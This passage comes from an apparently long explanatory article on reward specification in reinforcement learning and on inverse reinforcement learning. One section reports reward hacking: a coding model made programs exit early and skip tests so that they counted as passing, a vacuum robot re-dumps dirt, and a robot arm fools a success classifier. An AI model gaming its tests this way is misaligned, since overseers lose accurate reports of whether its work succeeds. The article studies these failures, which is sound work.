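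The rule also limits the scope of these results. A list with a single action for each state describes one deterministic policy, and, as already mentioned, there is always a reward that makes such a policy optimal. A reward could therefore have expressed the owner's request if it had been for the front window open and the back one shut. The failures concern sets of policies, orderings and tasks that depend on history.

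No reward can make one policy better than another if they differ only in states the agent never reaches, though this hardly matters in practice. Policies that choose actions at random are a more serious case. Under a Markov reward, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can be optimal only if every other way of playing is optimal too.

### Testing a task by computer

Abel and colleagues also gave Alice a way to find out whether her task has a reward. The value of a policy $\pi$ from the start state is

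$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. If Alice knows the environment, she can calculate these visit counts before choosing any rewards. "This policy must beat that one" then becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, a standard method for solving many such inequalities together, looks for the rewards that satisfy them by the widest margin. If the margin is positive, Alice has her reward. If it is zero, none exists.

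Every acceptable policy must beat every unacceptable one, but to check this it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their unacceptable neighbours, which differ from one of them by one action in one state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours. The check is sufficient because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one action at a time. Improving an unacceptable policy this way until it is optimal must produce one of these neighbours at some point, so the original policy can't be better than that neighbour, which the acceptable policies already beat.

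If rewards may take any value, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task. If Alice may use only a small fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1, matching an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

The method also needs an exact description of the environment. Alice can ask for one reward that works in several environments, but such a reward may not exist even when each environment has a suitable one. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and she wants Bob to take action 1 in state X and action 2 in state Y. In one house, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so he ends up in X, and a reward for being in X works. In another house the meanings are reversed, so the right actions take him to Y, and he would learn the opposite actions from the same reward. If the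 reward also depended on the action, Alice could reward the right actions directly.

Abel and colleagues measured how common these failures are by running the test on random tasks in small environments, usually with four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and two acceptable policies. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting and varied six factors, including the number of actions and the randomness of the environment. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward function that expressed them. The share of tasks that had one fell as the sets grew larger and, especially, as the policies in a set became less alike. A suitable reward function existed more often for the looser version of the task.

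Skalse and Abate's rule explains much of this. A reward function can express a pair of policies only if the two differ in a single state. Of the 3,240 possible pairs in an environment of that size, 324 do, so if every policy visits all four states, a reward function can express only one pair in ten. But few people would want a random pair of policies, so these experiments don't show how often real tasks can't be expressed by a reward function.

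In another experiment, Abel and colleagues used the method to design a reward for the grid with the fire. The agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose the safe move, at right angles to the way forward, and relied on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward expressed a different task.

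### Several objectives at once

Many practical tasks have several objectives. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective, and a rule determines which combination of returns is best. Skalse and Abate give four examples of such rules. An agent might pursue its objectives in strict order of priority, maximise the lowest return, meet as many targets as it can, or maximise one objective while keeping another above a minimum.

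They prove that if a Markov reward ranks all policies as the rule does, then a fixed weighted sum of the listed rewards does too. The rule depends only on the expected return for each objective, so any change in visits that leaves all of those returns the same must also leave the value under the single reward the same. Value is a linear function of the visit counts described above, and a linear function unaffected by all such changes must be a weighted sum of the returns. John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people. Since none of the four rules is a weighted sum, none has a Markov reward, apart from trivial cases such as a target that every policy meets.

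Suppose a mobile clinic serves two villages. It can spend the day in either the northern or the southern village and treat ten patients, or it can visit both and treat only four in each because the drive takes so long. The three plans yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the goal is to treat as many patients as possible in the worse-off village, the clinic should split the day, since that village then gets four patients treated instead of none.

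No sensible weighted sum selects that plan. If the northern village has weight $w$ and the southern one $1-w$, the plans score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two numbers is always at least 5. The split day could win only with negative weights, which would count treating patients as a loss. If the clinic could treat six patients in each village, equal weights would select the split day. With four, it lies below the straight line between the other two plans, in what researchers call a concave region of the Pareto front. (The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without losing on another.)

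The example changes if the clinic may toss a coin each morning to choose a village. It then treats an average of five patients in each village, which beats four if only averages matter, as they do in Skalse and Abate's theorem. If the reward weights the villages equally, the coin toss is optimal, but so is sending the clinic north every day. No Markov reward can rank the toss above both of the plans it mixes, and a goal that does so violates the independence axiom.

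The coin toss leaves one village with nothing every day, so if the goal applies to each day separately, the split day is still best. This goal does have a scalar reward, the number of patients treated that day in the worse-off village, which is 4 for the split day and 0 for the other plans. This reward is not a weighted sum of the two original rewards, and if the clinic makes many decisions during the day, the state must record how many patients have been treated in each village. Whether a task with several objectives has a scalar reward can therefore depend on whether the designer cares about averages or about each outcome.

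### Risk and the shape of the return

The four classical axioms allow ordinary caution about gambles. Economists describe this caution with a concave utility function, which gives each further gain less weight. The square root of the return is an example. But a Markov reward can't generally express such caution.

Suppose that each step pays 1 or 0 and the discount is 0.5. An agent paid on every step forever has a return of 2, an agent never paid has 0, and an agent paid only on the first step has 1. Now look for new rewards, $p$ for a paying step and $q$ for any other, that turn each return $G$ into $f(G)$. The three cases require

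$$2p = f(2), \qquad 2q = f(0), \qquad p + q = f(1).$$

So $f(1)$ lies halfway between $f(0)$ and $f(2)$. The square root function doesn't satisfy this, because its value at 1 is 1, while the halfway point is about 0.71.

Skalse and Abate's second theorem proves that, for any discount of at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only in their zero point and unit. The core of the proof is that an agent can combine steps to reach any return in a continuous range. With a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 1 or 0 at each step, for example, it can reach any return between 0 and 2 by following the number's binary digits. The same argument shows that the function $f$ that converts one reward's return into the other's must be a straight line over the whole range. A Markov reward therefore can't express the usual formulas for risk aversion,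 because they are nonlinear functions of the return.

The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, but a real environment may permit far fewer. If the environment branches like a tree and the agent never returns to a state, each state determines the whole history, and a reward can produce any $f$. Skalse and Abate object that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and that it would stop working in other environments. A more general solution is to add the discounted return so far and the current step's discount weight, $\gamma^t$, to the state. The reward at each step is then the change in $f$ divided by that weight, so the discounted rewards add up to $f(G) - f(0)$.

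### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate's last class, which they call modal tasks, is new to reinforcement learning. An example is "always be able to return to the start". The agent must avoid places from which it couldn't return, but it doesn't have to return, so the task concerns what is possible as well as what happens.

Suppose a cleaning robot must never enter a room it can't leave. For any one house, this is easy to write as a reward. If the cellar door locks behind the robot, the designer adds a penalty for entering the cellar. The same penalty would be wrong in a house where the cellar door opens from both sides. Tasks like this, stated in terms of what is possible for the agent, are called modal tasks. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really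 depend on what is possible.

A designer who knows the house can list the places to avoid, but reinforcement learning is most useful in environments that nobody has mapped, where the designer can't write such a list. Skalse and Abate sketch, but do not implement, a method in which the agent learns how easily it could get back to the start from each state and scales its main reward by that estimate. The method would still compute a scalar at every step, but the scalar would depend on what the agent had learned about its surroundings.

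### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

While theorists were finding tasks that no reward function expresses, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can represent every goal. They claim that pursuing even one simple reward, in a rich enough environment, would produce abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. Lecture slides from McGill University present the paper as a thought experiment.

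Silver and colleagues' best argument is that even a trivial goal is demanding in a complex world. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects would benefit from recognising pebbles, understanding tides, using tools and persuading people to help. These abilities would already be integrated, because they would all serve one goal. Silver and colleagues give the example of Go, where researchers had long studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned all of these from a reward for winning or losing. They argue that multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning are special cases that a solution to the general problem would cover.

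In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a list of rewards is the more general case, since a single reward is a list of length one. They also pointed out that a weighted sum can't select options in concave regions, such as the clinic's split day, and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priorities.

The strongest argument from critics of scalar reward is that an agent needs the separate scores behind a total to adapt quickly when priorities change. Suppose a self-driving car scores 8 for speed and 2 for economy on the motorway, and 5 and 6 on a country road. If speed counts three times as much as economy, the totals are 26 and 21, and the car should take the motorway. If the owner later gives both equal weight, the totals become 10 and 11. A car that stored the separate scores can switch to the country road at once, but one that stored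 only the original totals cannot work out the new ones and must learn again. Researchers call the first approach multi-policy learning, because the agent learns good policies for many possible weightings while it follows one of them.

Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They would rather give an agent several explicit objectives, which people could inspect and reweight when something goes wrong. This would make the agent's choices easier to explain, but it would protect only what people remembered to include in the objectives. They also accept that it wouldn't guarantee control of a superhuman system.

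The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Silver and colleagues need only some scalar reward that leads to intelligent behaviour, so a goal that no scalar can express doesn't refute them. The window example doesn't either, because they allow the environment to calculate rewards from the entire history. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several objectives internally, as they argue animals did through evolution, but they think designing them in is more practical. Their objection is most convincing against Silver and colleagues' remark that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. The remark is true, but some reasonable trade-offs aren't weighted combinations.

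### Ways around the limits

The least disruptive remedy is to add information to the state, which also worked for the coffee machine. If the robot's state at the back window records whether it left the front one open, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite expresses the owner's task. On the grid, recording the last direction is enough. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using their test as a warning that the state may leave out something the task depends on. Adding information enlarges the state space, however. Ten yes-or-no facts about the past can multiply the number of states by 1,024, and the agent needs experience of each.

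A larger state doesn't help with goals about averages, such as the clinic's long-run goal for the worse-off village. For these, the agent can keep its rewards as a list and train on the rule directly. If the rule is a smooth function $U$ of the expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$, Skalse and Abate suggest following its gradient, which by the chain rule is

$$\nabla_\theta U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\, \nabla_\theta J_i.$$

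Each update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient update on a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change as the policy changes. For the clinic, $U$ could be a smoothed version of the minimum. If the current policy treats an average of seven patients in the north and three in the south, nearly all the weight goes to the south. If the policy then starts treating more patients in the south than in the north, the weight moves to the north. Training still uses a scalar score at every update, even though no fixed reward is equivalent to the goal.

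Reward machines make the memory part of the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes them as finite state machines, which move between a fixed number of internal states as events occur and determine the reward. For the windows, the machine needs one state for "front open" and another for "front shut". It gives a reward of 1 at the back window if the robot does the opposite of what it did at the front.

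The designer also shows the machine to the agent, whereas most methods treat the reward as a black box. This lets the agent learn from cases that didn't happen. If the robot shuts the back window after opening the front one, it can also work out what the same action would have earned if the front window had been shut. In Toro Icarte and Klassen's experiments, agents that used the machine's structure in such ways needed less experience and ended up with better policies. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, but their memory is finite, so none can check that a robot has opened a window exactly as often as it has shut it, however long the run.

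A designer can also state the task in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next step", half of the owner's request becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{front open} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\ \text{back shut}).$$

A program can translate a linear temporal logic formula into a finite state machine that runs alongside the environment, and the agent then tries to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Linear temporal logic describes only what happens along a run, so the task "always be able to return" needs a branching-time logic, which can also state that a path back exists.

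Temporal logic frees the designer from choosing numbers, but the agent still has to learn from a finite number of trials. Suppose the task is never to drop a glass, and a robot can use either a grip that never slips or one that slips once in a million lifts. If the robot keeps lifting forever, the first grip satisfies the formula and the second is certain to violate it. Telling the grips apart takes around a million lifts. If the slip rate were one in a billion, it would take a thousand times as many, so no number of trials chosen in advance is always enough.

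Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2021 that this problem is general. A learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a bounded number of trials only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "Don't drop a glass in the next thousand lifts" meets this condition, but "never drop a glass" and "eventually reach the charging dock" do not.

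Discounting rewards avoids the difficulty by giving little weight to the distant future. With a penalty of 1 for the first dropped glass and a discount of 0.9, the two grips differ in value by only about 0.00001, so a robot that confuses them loses almost no discounted reward. But discounting can change which policy is best. If the robot earns 1 on reaching the dock, the same discount makes a 60% chance of arriving on the first step worth 0.6 and a certain arrival on the tenth step worth about 0.39. The robot would choose the 60% chance, although the formula requires only that it get there eventually.

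## Inferring the reward from behaviour

Reward machines and logical formulas still require somebody to state the task exactly, and many people can do a task well without being able to state it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task instead. A program looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration, and an agent then trains on that reward in the ordinary way.

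Driving is the standard example of a task whose reward is hard to specify. A driver keeps a safe distance from other cars, stays away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function would need an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng (2004) write in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. Parr (2024) illustrates the same problem in *Learning From Observing Behavior* by asking students at Brown University what they optimise when they ride a bicycle.

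### When a written reward goes wrong

A reward is misspecified if maximising it produces behaviour that its designer didn't want. In a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to clean up some dirt, dump it and clean it up again.

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a language model they were training to write programs, which they rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make programs quit before all the tests had run, which the training software counted as a success, and to make the testing tool skip tests. Passing the tests is a reasonable measure of working code only if nobody is looking for other ways to pass them.

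Designers usually respond to such failures by adjusting the reward and training again. Abbeel and Ng considered the difficulty of writing rewards by hand a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning, based on their own work with robots and conversations with engineers in industry. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward is already judging it by the behaviour it produces, so it makes sense to start from an example of the desired behaviour. Parr notes that this applies less well to a field like finance, where the reward is money and nobody needs to infer it.

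### What a reward adds to a demonstration

Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly because biologists who model an animal as maximising a reward don't know what that reward is. A foraging bee, for example, may weigh the amount of nectar against flying time and the risk from wind and predators, and biologists must determine the weight of each factor by observation. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for collective animal movement* (2022) uses the movements of a captive population of guppies to estimate the costs that govern how the fish move as a group.

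For people who build agents, the main question is why they should infer a reward when they could copy the demonstrated actions directly. Abbeel and Ng answer that the whole field rests on the idea that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The reward is much more succinct than the policy in one of their test environments, a grid of 128 by 128 cells. A policy has to list an action for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward needs only 64 numbers, one for each large block of cells, and about nine in ten of those are zero.

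The argument about transfer is that a reward can remain useful when the environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even a small change, such as a different amount of noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless, but the agent can work out a new policy from the same reward. A driver who moves from dry roads to icy ones still wants to avoid collisions, but has to brake much earlier.

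### The condition that a reward must meet

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. They assumed that the program knows how the environment works and that the reward depends only on the state.

Write the rewards of all the states as a list $R$ and their values under the expert's policy as a list $V$. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts, and $P_a$ the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. The rule that connects neighbouring values then becomes

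$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action leads to a better next state on average. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ for every action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

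$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when the unknown rewards $R$ satisfy one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action. A grid of 25 cells with four possible moves has 75 of these inequalities.

Consider a corridor of three cells in which the expert always moves right. Moving right in the last cell, or left in the first, leaves the expert in place. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$, the inequalities reduce to

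$$R_3 \ge R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9R_3 + 0.1R_2 \ge R_1.$$

Very different rewards satisfy them:

| Rewards in the three cells | Possible meaning | Values under the expert's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | a prize at the right end | 8.1, 9, 10 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | the further right, the better | 8.55, 9.5, 10 |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | the ends are pleasant, the right end more so | 8.6, 9, 10 |
| −1, −1, 0 | every step before the right end is a cost | −1.9, −1, 0 |
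| 0, 0, 0 | nothing matters | 0, 0, 0 |

A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert in any environment, because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and treat it as the central difficulty.

### Choosing with a linear program

Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert's choices matter. In each state, the gap is the value of where the expert's action leads minus the value of where the best alternative leads. Their program maximises the sum of these gaps, subject to the inequalities above and a cap on the size of each reward. Without the cap, scaling up all the rewards could widen the gaps without limit. The program also subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards, because Ng and Russell considered simpler rewards with many zeros more plausible. The objective and constraints are linear or easy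 to make linear, so the problem can be solved as a standard linear program.

In the corridor, the gaps add up to $3.8R_3 - 1.8R_2 - 2R_1$. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the program's solution is −1, −1 and 1. If $\lambda$ is between 2 and 3.8, the penalty on negative rewards in the first two cells outweighs what they add to the total, and the solution is 0, 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is above 3.8, the solution is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell suggested setting $\lambda$ just below the point where the whole reward vanishes, which here leaves a reward only at the right end. Most people would probably guess the same reward from watching the expert, but the program arrives at it because of the penalty, since the expert's behaviour fits the other rewards just as well.

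They tested their algorithms on small problems where they knew the true reward. One was a five-by-five grid with a reward in the top right corner, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The programmer Shaz-5 repeated this test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and recovered a reward close to the true one. In another of the original tests, a car had to get out of a valley and received −1 for every step until it reached the top of the hill. The algorithm could build its reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and the result had the same general structure as the true reward.

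The hardest test used a continuous square, and the program had only recorded runs of the expert's policy. It compared the expert with a set of other policies. It repeatedly found a reward under which the expert did better than all of them, computed the best policy for that reward and added that policy to the set. According to Sambuz's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides on the paper, evaluating each policy took 5,000 runs of 30 steps. The policy that was best for the inferred reward differed from the true best policy by 3% to 10%, but it did about equally well when scored with the true reward. In all of these tests, the expert was maximising a reward that the program could at least roughly represent.

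### Matching the expert's averages

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can do as well as the expert without ever finding the expert's true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. For a policy $\pi$, let $\mu(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature:

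$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right],$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ is the list of features at step $t$. The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. If the agent's totals are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, and the list of weights has length at most 1, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

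This holds for every possible $w$, including the true one, so the program only has to match the totals. It uses a loop like the one Ng and Russell used for recorded runs. In each round it picks the weights under which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin, then trains a new policy on the reward those weights define. It stops once the margin is small. The result may be a mixture of several policies, from which the agent picks one at random at the start of a run.

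How well matching averages works depends on the choice of features. Suppose the only feature were a car's position across the road. An expert who always drove in the middle would have the same average as an agent that tossed a coin and then drove the whole way on the far left or the far right. Abbeel and Ng avoided this particular problem by giving each lane its own feature.

In the driving simulation, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The car went faster than the other traffic, and 15 features described its situation. After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the policies the program had found and chose one for each style. The table shows the share of time the expert and the learned policy each spent in collision, and the weight the program put on collisions.

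| Driving style | Expert | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two experts crashed equally often, but for different reasons. For the driver who left the roadside to hit cars, the program gave collisions a large positive weight. For the one who stayed in the middle lane, it gave collisions almost no weight and being in that lane a weight of 0.81. A person watching would probably explain the two drivers as the program did. However, Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory makes guarantees only about performance, not about the weights.

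The theoretical bound on how many demonstrations the program needs is also very conservative. With 15 features and a discount of 0.9, the bound is about 19,000 runs for 95% confidence that the error is at most a tenth of the highest possible return. But two minutes of driving were enough to reproduce each style, judged by eye.

### The least committed explanation

Many policies can match the same averages, and in 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a principle for choosing among them. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature totals, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as close to random as possible. When chance plays no part in the environment, this distribution has a simple form:

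$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$. If two routes to work have a return of 1 and a third has a return of 0, the model predicts that the driver takes each of the better routes 42% of the time and the worse one 16% of the time. The expert no longer has to be perfect, because the model expects occasional poor choices and expects costly ones to be rarer.

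The program then searches for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program adjusts each weight in proportion to the expert's total for that feature minus the total the model currently predicts. If the expert spends more time on motorways than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. The weights stop changing when the totals match.

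This also deals with the zero reward. In the corridor, a reward of zero makes all sequences of moves equally likely, so ten moves to the right have a probability of one in 1,024, and almost any reward that favours the right end explains them better. But if the expert never errs, the method still can't distinguish a prize at the right end from a reward that rises steadily to the right, because multiplying either by a large enough number makes constant movement to the right almost certain.

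Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to drivers' GPS records on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. They estimated the drivers' preferences from about 20 road features, and the model could predict a driver's destination from the first part of the route.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the formula treats a lucky outcome as if the expert had chosen it. Ziebart later corrected this by making each choice depend only on what the expert could have known at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this version as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

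Most of these methods are slow because they solve a reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced a faster approach, generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two neural networks together. One chooses the agent's actions and the other learns to tell them from the expert's. The agent earns reward for actions that the second network mistakes for the expert's. Parr calls the results impressive but warns that such networks are fiddly. *Trust Region Reward Optimization* (2025) likewise describes adversarial training for inverse reinforcement learning as unstable and very sensitive to its settings. Newer methods update the reward and the policy together without adversarial training. They are more stable in practice, but the paper argues that they still lack a principled way to control how the reward changes.

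An agent can exploit a learned reward just as it can exploit a written one. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier that used camera images to estimate the probability that the robot had succeeded. The robot found an odd arm position that made the classifier output a probability of 1, although the object was not on the marker. To fix this, the researchers kept collecting the robot's own attempts during training and used them as examples of failure.

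### What a demonstration leaves undecided

The corridor has many matching rewards because it is small, but larger environments have the same problem. Lecturers at the University of Edinburgh teach it as a fundamental limitation of inverse reinforcement learning. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In lectures at EPFL in Lausanne, Cevher gives a general recipe for changing a reward without changing which policies are optimal:

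$$R'(s,a,s') = \alpha R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s') - \psi(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number and $\psi$ assigns any number at all to each state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, because whatever the agent gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving. The return changes only by $-\psi$ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Designers use this on purpose, to give an agent hints along the way without changing the task.

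In 2023 Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the reward several kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts, and compared this with what different uses of the reward require. If the agent will act in the same environment as the expert, the program can usually pick any matching reward except a degenerate one such as zero, but the choice can matter a great deal if the agent will act somewhere else.

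Suppose somebody locks the door to the last cell of the corridor. An agent with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 goes to the middle cell and stays there, while an agent with rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 goes to the left end. Both rewards explained the expert's behaviour perfectly while the door was open. This difference weakens the argument that rewards transfer better than policies. The expert's true reward would transfer, but a program that has observed the expert in only one environment may have inferred a different one.

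A program can also infer the wrong reward because it makes a false assumption about the expert. In the earlier choice between a button that gives a reward of 0.5 at once and one that gives 1 two steps later, an expert with a discount of 0.7 takes the 0.5. A program that assumes a discount of 0.9 would conclude that the delayed reward must be below about 0.62, and more demonstrations of the same choice would not correct the mistake. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models of behaviour are generally not robust to errors about the expert's discount or about how the environment works.

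### Goals and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more radical result in 2018. They described a person's behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Only the behaviour is visible. For the expert in the corridor, these explanations fit equally well:

- The expert wants to be at the right end and plans perfectly.
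- The expert wants to be at the left end and always picks the worst action for getting there.
- The expert wants nothing and moves right out of habit.

When theories fit the data equally well, researchers often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here. A few extra words can turn a short description of someone's behaviour into a description of a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does, or of a planner that always fails, with a reward of −1 for the same actions. A true account of the person's goals would also have to describe their forgetfulness, impatience and errors of judgement, so it is probably longer. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour the absurd explanations.

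Observing behaviour in more environments can't settle this question. If we already know how someone plans, locking the corridor's last door may show which of two rewards they have. But someone who wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and always plans as badly as possible, would act just like a perfect planner whichever doors were locked. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't provide.

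The usual reply is to make such an assumption openly. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, follow common practice and assume that an expert in state $s$ takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ is a positive number that measures how reliably the expert chooses well. If one of two actions is better by 1, an expert with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73% of the time, and one with $\beta = 5$ takes it more than 99% of the time. This rules out the expert who always does the opposite of what they want, because better actions are always more likely. It doesn't allow for systematic errors, such as a mistaken belief that a door is locked. Other models assume that people plan well but have wrong beliefs about how the world works, and they can attribute such an error to the belief.

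People infer each other's goals all the time, so some assumptions of this sort must work reasonably well. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, because people bring a lot of knowledge about human nature to the task. But the proof does mean that the inferred goal comes from both the demonstrator and whoever chose the model of the demonstrator.

### Other evidence and active teachers

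People can give feedback in ways other than demonstration. Baur and colleagues combine four kinds of feedback, each of which leaves some uncertainty about the reward. Demonstrations provide little information about situations that the expert avoids. Comparisons between two runs show which is better, but provide no information about trade-offs that neither run involves. Ratings on a scale put runs in order without showing how far apart they are. If a supervisor stops a robot, the robot has evidently done something unacceptable, but it doesn't learn what it should have done.

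Their method treats all of these as evidence about one hidden reward. For each kind of feedback, a formula gives the probability that a person with a certain reward would respond in that way. By Bayes' rule, the program multiplies these probabilities together:

$$p(R \mid D) \propto p(R) \prod_m p(D_m \mid R),$$

where $D_m$ is the feedback of type $m$ and $p(R)$ states how plausible the reward was beforehand. For stops, the formula adds up how far each action so far has fallen short of the best one. If every action falls short by 0.1, and the supervisor is of average strictness and forgets nothing, the chance of a stop is about 10% at the first step. By the fifth step it has risen to 39%, if the supervisor hasn't intervened before.

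The result can't be computed exactly in large problems, so neural networks approximate it. Baur and colleagues found that, across their benchmarks, rewards inferred from several kinds of feedback together were better than those inferred from one kind, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment. However, they simulated the feedback, so the experiments show that the method can combine evidence but not how well the formulas describe real people. The networks also estimate how uncertain each reward is, which could help a designer see where more feedback would be useful.

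Parr suggests another source of evidence, scored performances, and compares it to Olympic skating. Viewers see each skater's final score but not what the judges reward. If the score is a weighted sum of features, ordinary linear regression recovers the weights from enough scored performances, even if none of them is perfect.

A teacher who knows what the program is meant to learn can help further, because the best way to do a task is not always the best way to teach it. In the corridor, an expert who walks to the right a thousand times adds no information after the first few walks, but a teacher who locks the last door and then walks to the middle rules out at least one of the remaining rewards.

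*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Its algorithm first picks environments that rule out different sets of rewards, then picks questions within each that use little of the feedback budget. With the same budget, this led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the questions evenly. When the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most of any kind of feedback, because each one implies that the expert's action was better than every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most, because a teacher can compare two bad runs that no expert would demonstrate.

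Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that acts for a person in one task after another. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the agent surprises them by acting badly, and the aim is to keep the total number of surprises low. This suits a busy person better than planned lessons, but the agent has to make a mistake before it learns anything.

Researchers have also begun to apply these methods to language models. An expert's written answer serves as a demonstration, in which the text so far is the state and the next word is the action. Choosing a word just adds it to the text, so researchers don't have to estimate the effects of actions. *Trust Region Reward Optimization* lists reward modelling for language models among the uses of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and Baur and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues scaled a Bayesian method to language models in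 2025. Learning a reward has an advantage over copying the expert's answers, because the reward can score answers that no expert has written. Most reward learning for language models, though, starts from people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

### Copying without a reward

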